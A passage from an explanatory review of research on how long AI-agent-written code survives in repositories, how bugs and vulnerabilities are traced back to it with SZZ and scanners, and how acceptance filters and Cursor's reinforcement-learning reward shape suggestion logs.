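Rahman and colleagues tested the fear that AI-written code is disposable, using pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Because projects differ in how often they rewrite their code, they kept only repositories with both agent and human pull requests. Further filters for established projects left 2,794 merged pull requests from 215 repositories, and these pull requests had added 648,959 lines. They tracked every line until the end of 2025, which gave each one at least five months of follow-up. Their statistical model compares agent lines only with human lines in the same repository and adjusts for the size of the pull request.

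They grouped Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as supervised assistants because a developer typically starts each task and reviews the result. They analysed Devin separately because its maker presents it as an autonomous engineer. The grouping describes how people generally use the products, and the data do not show how closely anyone supervised a particular pull request.

| Code compared with human code | Hazard ratio, pull requests weighted equally | Hazard ratio, lines weighted equally |
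|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) |
| Supervised assistants | 0.76 (0.65 to 0.87) | 0.80 (0.60 to 1.07) |
| Devin | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) | 1.06 (0.65 to 1.71) |

Agent code lasted longer than human code when each pull request counted equally. By the end of 2025, developers or agents had modified 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human lines. The difference came from the supervised assistants, mainly Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code lasted about as long as human code. When each line counted equally instead, none of the differences was statistically significant.

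Rahman and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show why weighting matters. A repository has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and each of the other 99 adds 10 lines that never change. The share of human code that has changed is 91% if every line counts equally (10,000 of 10,990 lines), but 1% if every pull request counts equally.

Both calculations are valid. Weighting lines equally shows what happened to most of the code, which may come from a few huge pull requests. Weighting pull requests equally instead shows what happened to a typical contribution, and is closer to the unit that a reviewer checks.

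The study found no surge of early rewriting. Within 14 days of the merge, the window GitClear used for churn, 8.3% of lines from supervised assistants had changed, compared with 9.6% of human lines and 12.0% of Devin's. For all agents together, the hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks and fell to 0.65 after 90 days. These findings do not support the fear that AI-written code is disposable, but that fear concerned AI assistance in general, and the study covers only agents' pull requests.

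The finding that the assistants' code lasts longer is less certain, and quality is only one possible explanation. The assistants' typical pull request merged in June and the typical human one in April, so the later months of follow-up fell in different periods. When the researchers compared only code merged into the same repository in the same month, the ratio for supervised assistants was 0.96, with a wide interval of 0.74 to 1.24. The assistants also wrote more test code, which tends to stay unchanged for longer. Adjusting for the kind of file and its history removed about a quarter of the difference.

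Wrong labels seem to matter less. Removing the pull requests that the researchers had identified as human work in their audit left the overall ratio at 0.84.

### How measurement choices change the result

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same researchers (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then examined how much such results depend on method. They analysed the same pull requests in 88 ways, 44 for the supervised agents and 44 for Devin. They varied how they tracked lines, which files they included, what counted as a modification and whether they compared code across all repositories or only within each one.

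| Code compared with human code | Lasted longer | No significant difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

With 88 analyses, some significant results will appear by chance. To find out how many, the researchers shuffled the agent and human labels among the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as many "lasted longer" results as the supervised agents had. Devin had few significant results, no more than chance would produce.

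The direction of the finding for supervised agents is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain. The finding also rests largely on Copilot, whose ratio within repositories was 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95). The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1. Only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, which meant the within-repository comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold, so the lack of a significant difference does not mean that Devin's code lasted as long as human code.

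Software that checks only whether line 40 still has the same text reports a false change whenever someone adds a line above it. In one sample of code, 64.5% of human-written lines appeared to have changed when tracked by line number, compared with 29.0% when tracked by a method that follows lines through moves and renamed files. From one researcher's manual check of 300 lines, the research team estimated that 36% of the changes reported by line number were real, compared with 99% for the other method. The one analysis in which supervised agents' code changed sooner tracked lines by number.

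**Generated files.** Projects often store code that a program has produced, such as a bundled file for a website, and replace all of it with each rebuild. Human pull requests contained nearly all of these lines in the sample, mostly in a single file. Including them raised the modified share of human lines from 25.0% to 46.5%. It also made agent code seem to change at less than half the rate of human code in comparisons across repositories, mainly because of how often projects had rebuilt those files.

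A few very large pull requests can affect estimates of how long Devin's code lasts. One added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the main analysis, and only 4.8% of those lines changed. Across repositories, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when each line counted equally, 1.19 when each pull request did and 1.56 when each block of adjacent lines did. Devin's code therefore appears to last longer when lines are weighted equally, but to change sooner when pull requests or blocks are.

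A commit that rewrites 10,000 lines is closer to one event than to 10,000 independent ones. For Devin's code, treating every line as independent made the confidence intervals about 50 times too narrow. Under that assumption, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across repositories found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. Only 3 did when the researchers allowed for lines in the same repository changing together.

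About 19% of the edits to a line's content changed only whitespace. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automated check, and 111 of those changes did not alter the code's structure. When the researchers counted only structural changes, supervised agents' code had a ratio of 0.72 within repositories (0.48 to 0.92).

These averages also combine projects with very different results. In wandb/weave, 17% of the supervised agents' lines changed, compared with 93% of the human lines. In lyqht/mini-qr, 73% of the agents' lines changed, compared with 1% of the human lines, though the project had only 30 agent lines. A team would learn more about its own agents by measuring its own code than from either average.

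### More repairs despite similar survival

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They grouped all agents together, weighted lines equally and, like Rahman and colleagues, compared code within repositories. They found no significant difference in overall survival (hazard ratio 1.11, 0.85 to 1.45). This result is compatible with the hazard ratio of 0.91 that Rahman and colleagues found with equally weighted lines, since the two intervals overlap widely.

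The simple percentages give the opposite result, with 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines surviving to the end of the study. This is probably because the agent lines were younger on average and had less time to be modified. The percentages also mix projects that change their code at different speeds.

Xia and Miller also sorted the later commits by purpose to see why lines changed. They used commit messages and file types, and had an AI model classify the unclear commits. Corrective commits, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, changed agent lines at 1.49 times the rate for human lines (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The relative difference is large, but the absolute difference is about 13 lines in every 1,000. A bug fix can also change lines that had nothing wrong with them.

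Rahman and colleagues did not find the same pattern. In their first study, 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code were corrective, compared with 32.5% for human code, a difference that was not statistically significant. They classified commits by keywords, a method that can badly misclassify them. When they allowed keywords to match parts of words, "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" trailer that agents add, and ordinary commits were counted as security work.

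For the re-analysis, one researcher labelled 618 commits by hand to test the classifiers. Keyword rules agreed poorly with those labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.38), while three AI models agreed much better (0.69 to 0.71). For example, the keyword rules counted the commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines as a repair because its message began with "fix". After correcting for the AI models' errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the commits modifying code written by each group (people, supervised agents and Devin) repaired a defect.

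They also applied a version of Xia and Miller's design to their own data. The hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 with keyword-based labels and 1.37 with AI labels, and neither was statistically significant. The original result may still hold, because Xia and Miller's classifier agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 100 commits (kappa of 0.94) and their data covered a later period. Agent code may well need somewhat more repair, but the evidence so far depends heavily on how researchers classify commits.

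Xia and Miller also calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and looked for project characteristics associated with a higher ratio. The share of pull requests merged without review had the clearest association. Each additional 10 percentage points went with a ratio about 6% higher, so a project that merged half of its pull requests without review would have a ratio roughly 25% higher than one that merged a tenth of them without review.

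This fits the idea that reviewers catch weak agent code before it merges. The ratio compares agent code with human code in the same project, so a project's general pace of change cannot easily explain the pattern. But the result was barely statistically significant, and the six characteristics in the model explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The ratio also counts every kind of modification, so it does not show that unreviewed agent code needed more repairs.

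### Human code that lasted longer

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results for agents. They collected about 110,000 pull requests, mostly from June to August 2025, made by people and by five agents (Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules). They checked whether the lines added in each pull request's first commit were still unchanged up to three days, one week and three weeks later. Human commits kept all their added lines unchanged more often than any agent's commits did, but the differences were small.

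Requiring every line to survive makes large commits look worse. If each line independently has a 99% chance of surviving, a commit that adds 10 lines has a 90% chance of remaining intact, while one that adds 100 lines has a 37% chance. An agent that makes larger commits than people do could therefore score lower even if its lines last just as long.

The mix of projects may also affect how long agent code appears to survive. Popescu and colleagues note that most agent pull requests, unlike human ones, are in projects with very few stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. If less popular projects also change their code faster, agent code will look short-lived regardless of its quality.

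Rahman and colleagues tried a line-by-line version of this design on their own data. Three weeks after the merge, the shares of lines still unmodified were:

| Who wrote the code | Lines unmodified after three weeks |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 96.1% |
| Codex | 93.2% |
| People | 91.7% |
| Devin | 88.6% |
| Claude Code | 81.8% |
| Cursor | 77.2% |

Code from Claude Code and Devin survived less well than code written by people, as Popescu and colleagues had found, but code from Copilot and Codex survived at least as well. When Rahman and colleagues compared code only within the same repositories, the only significant difference was that Copilot's code lasted longer than people's. This suggests that differences between projects account for part of the original result, though the two datasets differ too much to confirm this.

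### Doubled output and a steady revert rate

All these studies use public projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a software company's internal records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer through AI. The company approached that goal in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

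The share of pull requests that developers later reverted did not rise, and neither did fixes after the merge. If AI had added a lot of code to the company's projects that soon had to be removed, at least one of these should have increased. However, a steady revert rate still means more reverts in total as the number of pull requests grows. If developers revert 2% of pull requests, doubling the number of pull requests from 1,000 to 2,000 raises reverts from 20 to 40.

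Human checking declined over the same period. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. Each human reviewer's load about doubled, and a larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the trend is hard to explain unless people paid less attention to each change.

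The revert rate may have held steady as human review declined because automated reviewers and better models made up for the lost attention, or because people noticed fewer faults. The newest code also had little time to fail, and it came from the months with the highest output. He et al. studied one company with generous access to AI tools, where developers chose when to start using them, so the result may not carry over to other firms.

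### What survival can show about checking

Like an edit soon after acceptance, a change after the merge may extend correct code instead of repairing it, and some early changes continue unfinished work. Devin typically modified its own code within three days of the merge. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of these commits and found that 14 continued the original task or started the next in a series of similar tasks. Copilot's changes to its own code typically came six weeks after the merge, and most were separate maintenance.

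People made most of the later changes in this sample, including 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code. In each of those commits, a developer, or a formatter she ran, changed some of the agent's lines after the merge, but the commit does not show that she checked the rest.

As in the editor, unchanged code may be correct or unread. Over months, it may also survive because nobody uses it. The faulty version of `charge` could last for years if no order came to exactly $100, or if the shop never launched the feature that needed it.

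Whether code changes also depends heavily on which file it is in. In their first study, Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files with agent contributions would change after the merge. Given one file that later changed and one that did not, a model that used only a file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months ranked them correctly 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the best model based on the words in the code. An agent's code in a file that changes often is therefore likely to change soon, however carefully someone checked it.

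Repairs are more informative, but they reflect checking both before and after the merge. A bug fix after the merge means that earlier checks missed the fault and that a person or tool found it later. Suppose two teams each merge 100 functions, 10 of them faulty. One team tests its software after release and repairs eight of the faulty functions within a month. The other doesn't test after release and repairs only the one fault that a customer reports. If nothing else changes, 92% of the first team's functions survive the month unmodified, compared with 99% of the second team's, even though nine of the second team's functions are still faulty.

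## Tracing defects and vulnerabilities back to accepted code

Suppose a developer accepts the faulty version of `charge` in March and commits it. In June, a customer who spent exactly $100 complains about getting no discount, and a colleague corrects the code. To attribute this bug to accepted code, a researcher has to join several records, and any of the joins can fail.

| Link | Where the evidence comes from | How it can break |
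|---|---|---|
| Accept event | The editor's log | Pasted code and agent edits may leave no such event |
| Committed line | A provenance record or an AI tool's signature | The signature is missing or covers human code too |
| Later fix | Commit messages or a list of bug reports | Nobody finds the bug, or the message is misleading |
| Line at fault | The project's history | Someone reformatted the line in the meantime |
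| Comparison group | Similar code that people wrote | The human code is older or does a different job |

The large studies of AI-written code leave out the accept event and start from committed code.

### How SZZ finds the commit behind a bug

The usual way to get from a fix to the line at fault is the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It works backwards:

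1. Find the commits that fixed bugs, usually from a bug number or a word such as "fix" in the message.
2. List the lines that each fix deleted or changed.
3. Run `git blame` on the version just before the fix to see which commit last wrote each of those lines.
4. Treat those commits as the likely origin of the bug.

If the comparison in `charge` is on line 40 of its file, the history might look like this:

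| Commit | Date | Message | Line 40 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March | Add order charges | `if p > 100:` |
| B | 10 April | Add receipts | `if p > 100:` |
| C | 2 June | Fix #234, no discount at $100 | `if p >= 100:` |

Commit C fixed the bug by changing line 40. SZZ identifies commit A as the source of the bug because A was the last commit to write that line before the fix. Commit B changed the file after A but did not touch line 40. If the researcher also knows that line 40 came from a completion, the researcher attributes the bug to AI-written code.

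**Refactoring.** Suppose commit B had also renamed `p` to `price`. SZZ would then identify B as the source of the bug because it was the last commit to change line 40, although the mistake was already there. If a person wrote A and an agent did the renaming, the bug would be attributed to the agent. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) describes versions of SZZ that skip refactoring. Another version, for security flaws, follows each line back to the earliest commit that modified it. That solves the renaming problem but identifies the wrong commit when the first version of a line was right and a later edit broke it.

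Suppose a function called `load_settings` fails when its file does not exist. A developer who fixes this by adding a check deletes nothing, so `git blame` has no line to trace. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes this as a basic limit of the original tracing algorithm. This limit matters for studies of checking because a forgotten case is easy to overlook in code that otherwise looks right.

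**Mislabelled and mixed fixes.** Some commits labelled as fixes repair no bug, like the one that restyled Devin's lines, and some repairs have commit messages that don't mention a bug. A real fix can also include unrelated changes. If commit C had also tidied line 80, SZZ would trace the bug to whoever wrote that line too.

The frequency of these errors is hard to measure because researchers rarely know which commit caused a bug. *SZZBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using controlled project histories in which that commit is known in advance.

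### A rough version of SZZ across millions of fixes

In their census of AI commits, Khosravani and Mockus used a simplified SZZ that looks at files instead of lines. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an AI tool had made the previous commit to the same file. They divided the share of fixes that followed an AI commit by the AI tool's share of all commits in the project. If the tool made 30% of the commits but preceded 10% of the fixes, the ratio would be 0.33.

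The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for the agent OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, another coding assistant. Khosravani and Mockus, whose analysis covers more than 60 million fixes, take this as evidence that AI commits do not systematically introduce more defects.

The ratios are probably too favourable to AI, because they count only the fixes that people made. A developer who writes code with Claude Code may well use it to repair that code too. There could be many such repairs, since 55.4% of Claude Code's commits contained bug-fix keywords, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. The keywords are fairly reliable. In a sample of 288 commits, 91% of the commits with these keywords were real fixes, and 82% of all the real fixes contained them.

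The file-level shortcut is another weakness. In the example above, it would identify commit B, which only added receipts. Khosravani and Mockus compared the shortcut with line-level SZZ on 357 cases, and the two methods agreed in 99% of them on whether the earlier commit came from AI or a person. But line-level SZZ attributed only about four of those cases (1.1%) to AI, so labeling every earlier commit human would also have matched it about 99% of the time.

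### What static scanners count

A static scanner searches code for known risky or faulty patterns without running it. It can find faults that SZZ would miss because nobody has fixed them. But its findings are warnings, and many concern code that works.

In a project called hysteria2, one warning concerned a call Copilot had written that passes a command to the operating system with the setting `shell=True`. That setting is dangerous if an outsider can influence the command, but here the command was fixed text, so nobody could exploit the line as it stood. A developer later removed the setting as a precaution. The mistake in `charge`, by contrast, would probably produce no warning, because `>` and `>=` are both valid code.

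Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used scanners to follow problems from the commit that introduced them. They collected 302,579 commits signed by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin from 6,299 GitHub projects, each with at least 100 stars. They scanned the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files changed in each commit, before and after the commit, and counted an issue as introduced only if it was new and on a changed line.

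They found 484,366 issues:

| Type | Issues | Share | Commits with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells, such as unused variables | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness, such as undefined variables | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security, such as unsafe file paths | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

All the issues that the scanners detected came from 9.1% of the commits, which introduced an average of 17.5 each. Correctness problems appeared in about one commit in 180. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

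Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project and found 22.7% still there. In the web-archiving program ArchiveBox, Claude Code wrote a block that silently ignored every error, and a fix followed within hours. A web request without a time limit, which Devin added to another project in December 2024, was among the issues that remained.

The surviving share does not fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% after nine months. Most of the issues that disappear may do so early, or the older commits may differ from the newer ones. An issue also counts as resolved if someone deletes the whole file, so the 77.3% that disappeared are not all repairs, let alone evidence that someone noticed a problem.

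Two of the researchers checked 99 sampled issues by hand. They judged 85.9% to be real and found that the software had correctly determined whether an issue survived in 84.8% of cases. The study's percentages are therefore approximate, but accurate enough to show that AI-written commits add some lasting problems.

Liu and colleagues' study has no human comparison group, so it does not show that AI adds more problems than people do. They left this group out deliberately because unsigned commits may also contain AI code. They suggest that too much trust in the tools leads developers to accept faulty code, but their data contain no accept events or records of review.

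### Comparing AI code with older human code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, tried to solve the comparison problem by looking back in time. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and matched each comment to the function or file it described. The match was correct for 87 of 100 sampled functions and 98 of 100 sampled files.

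They then looked for human code in the same language and project, from before the project's first known AI commit. Where possible, they chose code from a nearby folder and within 20% of the same length. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other small units, and for 7,471 whole files.

The scanner CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were practically equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code. AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C and JavaScript and fewer in Java and Python.

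Most of the overall gap seems to come from harmless unused code. Two categories of unused code made up 44.6% of the alerts for AI code and 51.0% for human code. If those shares apply to all the alerts, unused code accounts for about 4.5 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 6.9 per 1,000 lines of human code, a difference that makes up roughly 70% of the overall gap. Older code may have had more time to accumulate variables that are no longer used.

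Mao and colleagues also tracked the code after it was committed and found little difference in the first week. Over 30 and 90 days, more people made more changes to the AI code, and a fix was slightly more likely to follow. The extra work came from a minority of cases that developers changed repeatedly.

The AI code had fewer alerts but needed somewhat more fixing. Both results can be right, because scanners and developers find different faults. The way the researchers matched human code to AI code may also have contributed to the extra fixing. They took human code only from stable periods, when the project was neither growing nor shrinking quickly, but set no such condition for the AI code. Code added during rapid growth is likely to change more, whoever wrote it.

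An earlier scan, reported by Schreiber and Tippe (2025) in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, had no comparison group. In February 2024, they collected files whose comments credited an AI tool, which was ChatGPT in more than 90% of cases. Of the 7,117 files they could analyse, 861 (12.1%) had at least one finding that matched an entry in CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python and about 9% for JavaScript.

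The study treats everything after the comment as AI-written, although the first finding was typically 43 lines below it and may sometimes have been in human code. Its ranking of tools is also doubtful. It reports one weakness per 1,739 lines of Copilot's Python and one per 399 lines of ChatGPT's, which makes Copilot look much safer. Dividing total lines by total findings reverses the order, giving about 163 lines per finding for Copilot and 229 for ChatGPT. The published figures may be averages across files, which a few long files with a single finding each can skew.

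### Published vulnerabilities

A published vulnerability usually has stronger evidence behind it than a scanner alert, because somebody has reported a specific flaw in a specific program. Most of these flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public list of known vulnerabilities.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts CVEs that AI-written code introduced. According to *ai wrote the code the cve is still yours*, by the security firm AppSec Labs, the project traces a vulnerability through `git blame` to the original commit, then looks for more than 15 kinds of AI signature, such as bot email addresses and co-author lines. This method applies SZZ to security flaws. The radar found 78 cases from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical in severity.

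The monthly count rose from 6 cases in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Developers were probably committing more AI-written code, but they may also have been signing more of it, or researchers may have been examining more of the projects that use it.

The radar can't trace every vulnerability to its source, so its count of 78 among 46,831 scanned advisories doesn't mean that AI causes 0.2% of vulnerabilities. Only 24% of those advisories came with a fix, which the radar needs for tracing. Many projects also have few AI signatures left. Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech told The Register, in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that the AI assistant OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but that only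 about 20 of them show clear signs of AI. From projects like this, he estimates that the true number of cases is 5 to 10 times the count. His estimate is an informed guess, since OpenClaw is hardly a typical project.

One of the radar's OpenClaw cases also involved missing code. A chat plug-in was supposed to accept messages only from people on a list, but it let everyone in if the list was empty. A developer could fix that by adding one check without deleting anything, in which case basic SZZ would find no commit to blame.

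AppSec Labs writes that these flaws reached users "because somebody pressed Accept on automatically generated code." The radar has no accept events, so it cannot support that explanation. Many of its recent cases involve Claude Code, which can edit and commit files without anyone pressing Accept.

Another approach is to guess from the style of vulnerable code whether a person or AI wrote it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, applied a classifier to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs and concluded that people had introduced over 75% of the vulnerabilities. On test data with equal amounts of AI and human code, the classifier was right 71.8% of the time. Judging from its other scores, it misclassified about 29% of the human code as AI code. At the same error rate, it would have attributed about 29% of the vulnerabilities to AI even if people had written them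 all. It attributed less than 25% to AI, so the study is poor evidence that AI introduced any particular share.

Vulnerability records can also be misleading. The commit linked in an advisory is often the repair, so an AI signature on it may mean that an agent fixed the flaw. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which studies AI-assisted security repairs, warns that the link can also lead to a test, a release or a documentation change. Some published vulnerabilities don't exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. They had still reached the US government's official database.

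### When AI and people do different work

Even with perfect labels and tracing, comparing defect rates can mislead if developers use AI for different work than they do themselves. Suppose new features have 10 defects per 1,000 lines and maintenance has 2, no matter who writes the code. If AI writes mostly new features and people do mostly maintenance, the AI code will have a higher defect rate.

| | Share that is new features | Share that is maintenance | Defects per 1,000 lines |
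|---|---|---|---|
| AI code | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 |
| Human code | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 |

AI code appears to have 2.3 times as many defects, although authorship has no effect, because the type of work confounds the comparison. Comparing new features with new features and maintenance with maintenance removes the difference, since AI and human code both have a defect rate of 10 for new features and 2 for maintenance. A larger sample would not correct the confounding, just as it would not correct wrong labels.

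Devin's work is a real example of the mix changing. Khosravani and Mockus sorted it by the labels in pull request titles and commit messages. New features made up 45% of its labelled pull requests but only 21% of its labelled direct commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. At the invented defect rates above, and counting everything except new features as maintenance, Devin would have 5.6 defects per 1,000 lines in a study of pull requests, about 50% more than the 3.7 it would have in a study of commits.

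Mao and colleagues matched by project, language and length, which removes some of these differences but not differences in the kind of work. The higher vulnerability rate for vibe-coded commits in *SWE-chat* may reflect such differences too. The bias could also make AI code look safer than it is, if developers give AI the routine jobs and keep the difficult ones for themselves.

Code age causes a similar problem, as it does in studies of survival. AI-written code tends to be newer, so its bugs have had less time to be found. A fair comparison follows both groups for the same length of time, for example by counting only the bugs fixed within 180 days of each merge.

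### Studies that begin with the accept event

No published study appears to trace individual accept events to later defects. Sahoo and colleagues followed accepted Ansible suggestions, but only to see whether users edited or deleted them. *SWE-chat* goes further by linking agent sessions to commits, but it scans the code for risky patterns at the time of the commit and doesn't look for bugs that someone fixed later.

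*Between the Commits* uses full session transcripts to find errors that Claude made and corrected before committing code. It covers a single 21,000-line program, written entirely by Claude over 25 sessions and 210 commits. In 14.3% of the instances where Claude generated code, the project's tests caught a real error before the commit.

Checking caught those errors before they entered the project's history, so SZZ could not find them. A study of later defects includes only the errors that checking missed. The 14.3% is a minimum, because Claude wrote both the code and the tests and may have overlooked the same cases in each. It doesn't measure human acceptance, since the person gave instructions and wrote no code.

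A company could trace bugs back to accepted suggestions using data that many companies already hold. It would need the text of each accepted suggestion and the time it was accepted, a provenance record that survives squash merges, and bug reports linked to fixes. It could then test, for example, whether suggestions that developers accept in under a second cause more bugs than those they look at for longer.

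The study would have to be large. Suppose a company follows 10,000 accepted suggestions and later traces bugs to 50 of them. If half of the 10,000 were accepted quickly and that half included 30 of the 50 faulty suggestions, the difference could easily be chance. Developers also accept short, simple code faster, so the company would have to compare suggestions of similar difficulty.

### What a defect shows about checking

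If a fault was present when the code merged, the checks before the merge either missed it or never took place, but the fault alone cannot show which. Three developers could each have committed the faulty version of `charge`. One accepted it without reading it. Another read line 40 and thought `>` was what the shop wanted. The third tested the function with orders of $99 and $150 and got the right answer both times. The commit, the fix and the SZZ result would be identical, although the third developer checked more than many people would.

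Fourth, the code may have been correct when she accepted it. If the shop originally gave the discount only above $100 and changed the rule in May, a colleague might still call the June commit a fix. SZZ would then identify her commit as the source of the defect, even though checking the code in March would not have helped.

The number of defects is also a poor measure of how much a team checks. One team might accept 100 faulty suggestions and catch 90 of them, while another accepts 10 and catches none. Both end up with 10 defects. The first team may have a worse tool or harder work, but it is clearly checking, while the second may not be checking at all.

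Some defects narrow down how the code could have been checked. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, `cache`. Python reports an error whenever it reaches such a line, so a single test of that function would have exposed the mistake. The mistake remained for 42 days before a maintainer fixed it. Somebody may have read the change before it was merged, but it is very unlikely that anyone had run that line and looked at the result.

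## What happens when acceptance or retention becomes the goal

Companies that make coding assistants also use their logs to decide which suggestions to show and how to train their models, so developers' earlier reactions help shape the suggestions that appear later. If the acceptance rate then rises, developers may have changed how they treat suggestions, or the software may have become better at predicting what they accept.

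### Hiding suggestions that developers would reject

A display filter estimates the chance that a developer will accept a suggestion, and shows nothing if that chance is too low. Copilot seems to have had one by 2022. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes Parth Thakkar's finding that Copilot calculated a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. The three Cursor researchers don't know what the score predicted, but their best guess is acceptance.

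Mozannar and colleagues worked out where the threshold should be if the aim is to save time. A suggestion costs the developer the time she spends waiting for it and checking it. If she accepts it, she saves the time she would have spent writing the code, minus the time she spends editing it. The software should therefore show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

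Suppose a developer does not have to wait, spends 5 seconds checking a suggestion, and would need 25 seconds to write the code herself or 5 to edit the suggestion. The threshold is 5 / (25 − 5), or 25%. If she checks for only one second, the threshold falls to 5%, so under the formula the least careful developers should see the most suggestions. The formula counts checking only as lost time, and it counts a wrong suggestion that she accepts and never repairs as time saved.

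The researchers could not estimate most of these times from telemetry, so they filtered on the predicted chance of acceptance alone. In a test on old logs, their filter could hide 52.9% of suggestions, of which developers had rejected 91.3%. The researchers calculated that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, which they said was likely an overestimate. Their own percentages give a rate of 38%. Of every 1,000 suggestions, developers accepted 225. The filter would hide 529, including 46 that developers had accepted, leaving 179 acceptances among the 471 still shown. The filter would therefore raise the acceptance rate by more than two thirds even though developers would accept about a fifth fewer suggestions.

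A small trial with real users shows how the choice of denominator affects such gains. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* tested a filter that uses only editor activity, such as typing speed and recent acceptances, and has no access to the code. Nine developers used the assistant regularly.

| | Before the filter | With the filter |
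|---|---|---|
| Requests for a suggestion | 2,319 | 2,190 |
| Suggestions the filter allowed | 2,319 | 1,422 |
| Accepted | 427 | 486 |
| Accepted, as a share of those allowed | 18.4% | 34.2% |
| Accepted, as a share of requests | 18.4% | 22.2% |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled, although the language model stayed the same. Hiding suggestions cannot account for the whole increase. If developers had accepted the same 18.4% of requests as before, and the filter had hidden only suggestions they would have rejected, the rate would have reached only 28.4%. The rest may have come from different work, growing familiarity with the tool or fewer interruptions. The trial compared two periods without random assignment, so its results can't separate these causes.

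The filter's most influential input was the developer's own recent acceptance rate. Someone who rejects several suggestions in a row is therefore likely to see fewer, and two colleagues may see quite different selections. Jiang and colleagues also designed their acceptance predictor as a personal filter. The careful developer in the earlier example accepts 800 of 1,000 suggestions. If a filter hides 100 of the 200 he would reject, his acceptance rate rises from 80% to 89%, although he checks exactly as before. An analyst could tell that the filter caused the rise only if the log also recorded the suggestions it hid.

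Timing can change the log in a similar way. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), developers dismissed 8.3% of suggestions within 0.3 seconds when the assistant showed them without a delay, but only 0.3% when the delay adapted to the developers' reactions. The rate fell because the software stopped interrupting developers as they typed, but someone comparing the two logs might conclude that they had started reading suggestions more patiently.

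### Cursor's reward for accepted suggestions

Cursor went further in 2025 and trained the model itself on these reactions. Its Tab model, which predicts the developer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor used reinforcement learning, a method that gives each of a model's actions a numerical reward and adjusts the model to earn more. Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified reward:

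- 0.75 if the developer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if she rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show a suggestion above that level and show nothing below it. A company can choose any other threshold *t* by setting the reward at 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

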